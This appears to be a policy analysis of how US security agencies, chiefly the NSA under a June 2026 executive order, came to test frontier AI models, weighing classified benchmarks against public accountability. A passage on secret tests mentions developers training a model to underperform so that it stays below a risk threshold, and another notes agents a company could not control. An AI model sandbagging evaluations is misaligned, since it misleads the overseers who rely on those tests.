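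The results are also hard to share. Suppose the company has seen the model's answers to 50 questions. If the NNSA reports that 41 were correct, the company cannot tell which nine were wrong. If it reports that all 50 were correct, it has confirmed every secret in those answers. The agency could safely disclose that it had tested the model, describe the method in general terms and perhaps publish an overall judgement, but it could not publish the questions or the correct answers.

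The company needs more than an overall judgement to fix anything. Anthropic and the NNSA have worked together on this problem, and in 2025 Anthropic described a program, called a classifier, that they had developed to separate worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones about subjects such as power stations or medicine. The NNSA supplied warning signs that it could share, so Anthropic's staff could build the classifier without learning the secrets behind them.

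Anthropic's arrangement with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is probably the best argument for involving a security agency. Anthropic could not have worked out all the warning signs safely by itself, and the NNSA did not need power over Anthropic to help. But the filter only screens conversations and does not measure a model's knowledge. Outsiders also cannot check whether the NNSA chose good warning signs.

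Few other tests need this much secrecy. Classified information can improve tests of a model's hacking ability, for example by showing what foreign hackers are trying to do, but civilian testers can learn a great deal without it.

### Trump's order of June 2026

By May 2026, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The White House prepared an order that would have given agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop, but Trump postponed it hours before he was due to announce it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he did not want the government to slow innovation.

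The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days and gave the NSA a more central role. The White House told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests) for AI models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.

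A developer can take part as follows:

1. It asks the government whether a model it is still developing would count as covered.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

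The 30 days end when the company releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a company planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September.

The order does not require developers to do any of this. Under section 3(c), the testing provisions do not authorise a compulsory system of licences, permits or advance clearance. The NSA therefore gained more influence over testing than any security agency had in 2023, but no legal power to stop a release. When the government restricted models that month, White House offices made the request to OpenAI and the commerce secretary gave the order to Anthropic.

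Breaking Defense (2026) points out that companies cannot opt out of the benchmark itself, because the NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer agrees. This matters most for models already on sale, which the agency can study like any other customer. For an unreleased model, the agency needs the developer's help or some other source of information.

Biden's public definition of a dual-use foundation model covered more than hacking, whereas Trump's order sets a secret threshold based only on hacking ability. A specialised virology model could be very dangerous and still fall outside Trump's order, because it might be useless at breaking into computers. The 2024 memorandum would have sent that model to the civilian institute to be tested for biological risks.

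Civilian departments still have a role in the new system. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair, and the commerce secretary has to be consulted on the testing programme through NIST. But CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, had become much weaker. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration had cut its staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting a further $700 million from its budget. Even with an equal formal role, CISA would have less influence than the NSA.

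CAISI, the civilian successor to the AI Safety Institute, also lost some of its independence. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its tests while they implemented the new order. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together, but argued that CAISI's public tests had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models, which they could not have done if the results had stayed secret.

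Three days after signing the testing order, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum. A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the old memorandum was outdated and burdened the government's use of AI with "ideological mandates". The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs security agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry so that they can use the most advanced models. It is mainly about adoption, whereas Biden's also included a detailed plan for testing.

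Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, telling a conference in August, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. "Access" could mean an account on a company's service, a copy running on government computers, or permission to test a model's safety, and the agency would need different safeguards for each.

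Britain has kept its model testing in a civilian ministry, but its security agencies also benefit from it. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute. A civilian institute can therefore give security agencies access to a model without putting them in charge of evaluating it.

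### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an order Trump had signed five days earlier told federal agencies to use the term in official communications and imposed no duties on companies.

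The task force's leadership extends beyond security agencies. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and have 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. They will also review how the government learns about AI-related breaches and hacks, which is useful after OpenAI's incidents that summer.

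According to the Wall Street Journal, the charter calls for ways to strengthen the government's response under existing powers, so the task force is unlikely to become a licensing authority without a new law or further order. It has no published power to approve models.

Clayton did not describe his job mainly as oversight. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Trump had insisted that the task force keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that the country could deal with the dangers better if it led. This is a serious argument if the main danger is a hostile state with a better model, but much less helpful if it is an American company rushing a model that it cannot control, which OpenAI's agents had shown was possible.

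At their December meeting, according to CNA, members of the task force and the companies that had signed the White House accord repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, which keeps messages and payments secure, did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Intelligence agencies are well placed to make that judgement, but the public has to take it largely on trust.

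### The case for a larger role

The case for involving security agencies in oversight is strongest where they have information that can't safely be shared, as with nuclear weapons. They may also know that a foreign group is trying to steal a particular model, or which kinds of software flaw the group is looking for. Without this information, a civilian tester could spend months testing for an attack that no one is planning and miss one that is already under way.

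Security agencies have buildings, computers and staff that can handle classified information. A civilian institute would need years to replicate these, and paying for two sets of secure laboratories would be wasteful. Jenny Marron, executive director of the research institute IAPS, welcomed Trump's order partly because it began to build the institutions the government would need as models improved.

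Security agencies can share knowledge and facilities without taking control of oversight. NSA staff can join a civilian team, as they did in TRAINS, and the nuclear laboratories can test a model on behalf of an institute that deals with the company. US officials briefed AI companies on cyber threats in 2023, long before the NSA had a formal role in testing. Speed is a better argument for putting the NSA in charge. If a model can attack thousands of networks next week, the agency that has to respond may not want to wait for another office to arrange access.

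Early access also gives defenders a head start. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* thinks this is the real purpose of the new tests, since no one can yet certify a model as safe. On this view, the government learns what is coming, repairs its own systems and perhaps gains an advantage over its rivals. That is valuable, but closer to intelligence-gathering than public oversight, and a government should not present it as proof that somebody has checked the model on the public's behalf.

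### Secrecy and accountability

The testing framework is unpublished, and according to CBS News, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra, the first model it rated as a critical cyber risk. Without his statement, the public might not have known whether the government had examined it.

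There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train a model to do well on a published test, or to do badly and stay below the threshold. Attackers could also learn from it which abilities worry the government most. The Semafor columnist accepts that offensive and defensive methods should stay private, but points out that nobody uses secret procedures to approve medicines or test car safety.

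Officials can keep the test questions private and still publish which subjects they test and how many models they have examined. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes the executive order as a move away from public discussion of AI safety towards national security assessment. The government could use classified assessments without giving up so much public discussion.

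Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch an error. The agency might overlook a dangerous model if the threshold is too high, or a company might delay a useful product for little reason if it is too low. Outsiders could not see the standard, so they would have no good way to challenge the decision.

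The programme is voluntary, but this only partly limits the harm the label can do. The label still determines which companies the government asks for early access, and officials then help to choose the trusted partners. The order has no public criteria for choosing these partners, so one hospital group or software company might receive months of protection that a competitor does not, without either learning why.

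Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. She would leave the final decision with officials and have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would be a clear improvement. However, the centres would not be fully independent of the government, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Their reports should therefore also go to a civilian body and to Congress.

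### An agency that also wants to use the model

The NSA protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, and by August 2026 it had reportedly begun experimenting with Mythos for both purposes. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency was using the model to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

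If an unreleased model found a serious flaw in a popular operating system during NSA testing, the agency could tell the manufacturer, which would protect everyone who uses the system, or keep quiet so that American spies could exploit the flaw until someone else found it. The clearinghouse under Trump's order is supposed to coordinate repairs, but the order does not require the NSA to send it every flaw the agency discovers while testing a model. This conflict also affects the agency's judgement of the model, since its hackers could want the same ability that a regulator might want the developer to remove.

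Supporters of a role for the NSA can fairly argue that people who attack computers know best how to defend them, which is a good reason to use the agency's hackers as testers. Their expertise is a weaker reason to let the agency also decide what counts as dangerous and how much anyone else may know about it. The Department of Energy was instructed in 2023 to build its tests solely for protection, which was a better model, although it is hard for outsiders to verify that such a condition is met.

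The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which has its own interests as a customer of AI companies. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA kept using Anthropic's technology during the dispute. An agency in this position might be too harsh on a supplier because its department is fighting the company, or too lenient because it badly wants the product. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but a civilian tester would be under less pressure.

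Trump's June memorandum adds to the difficulty. According to the White House fact sheet, agencies must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This would protect commanders from a supplier switching off a system during an operation, but it could also delay a company that needs to change a model quickly because it is behaving dangerously, since the approval would have to come from the customer that relies on it. The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. Kosiba said that people at the NSA would always check that its use of AI complied with the law.

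### What the agencies might overlook

Security agencies naturally look for the dangers they know; the NSA's benchmark, for example, covers hacking. The White House told developers in August that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the programme would cover only the leading American developers' best models and exempt cheaper ones. These choices keep the work manageable, but open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones.

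The NSA at least understands hacking better than most, but the order leaves a larger gap by not assigning other risks to anyone. Biden's memorandum had assigned testing for biological weapons, autonomous behaviour and, where appropriate, discrimination. CAISI can still study these subjects, but it cannot easily warn anyone about what it finds because it has to pause its public reports.
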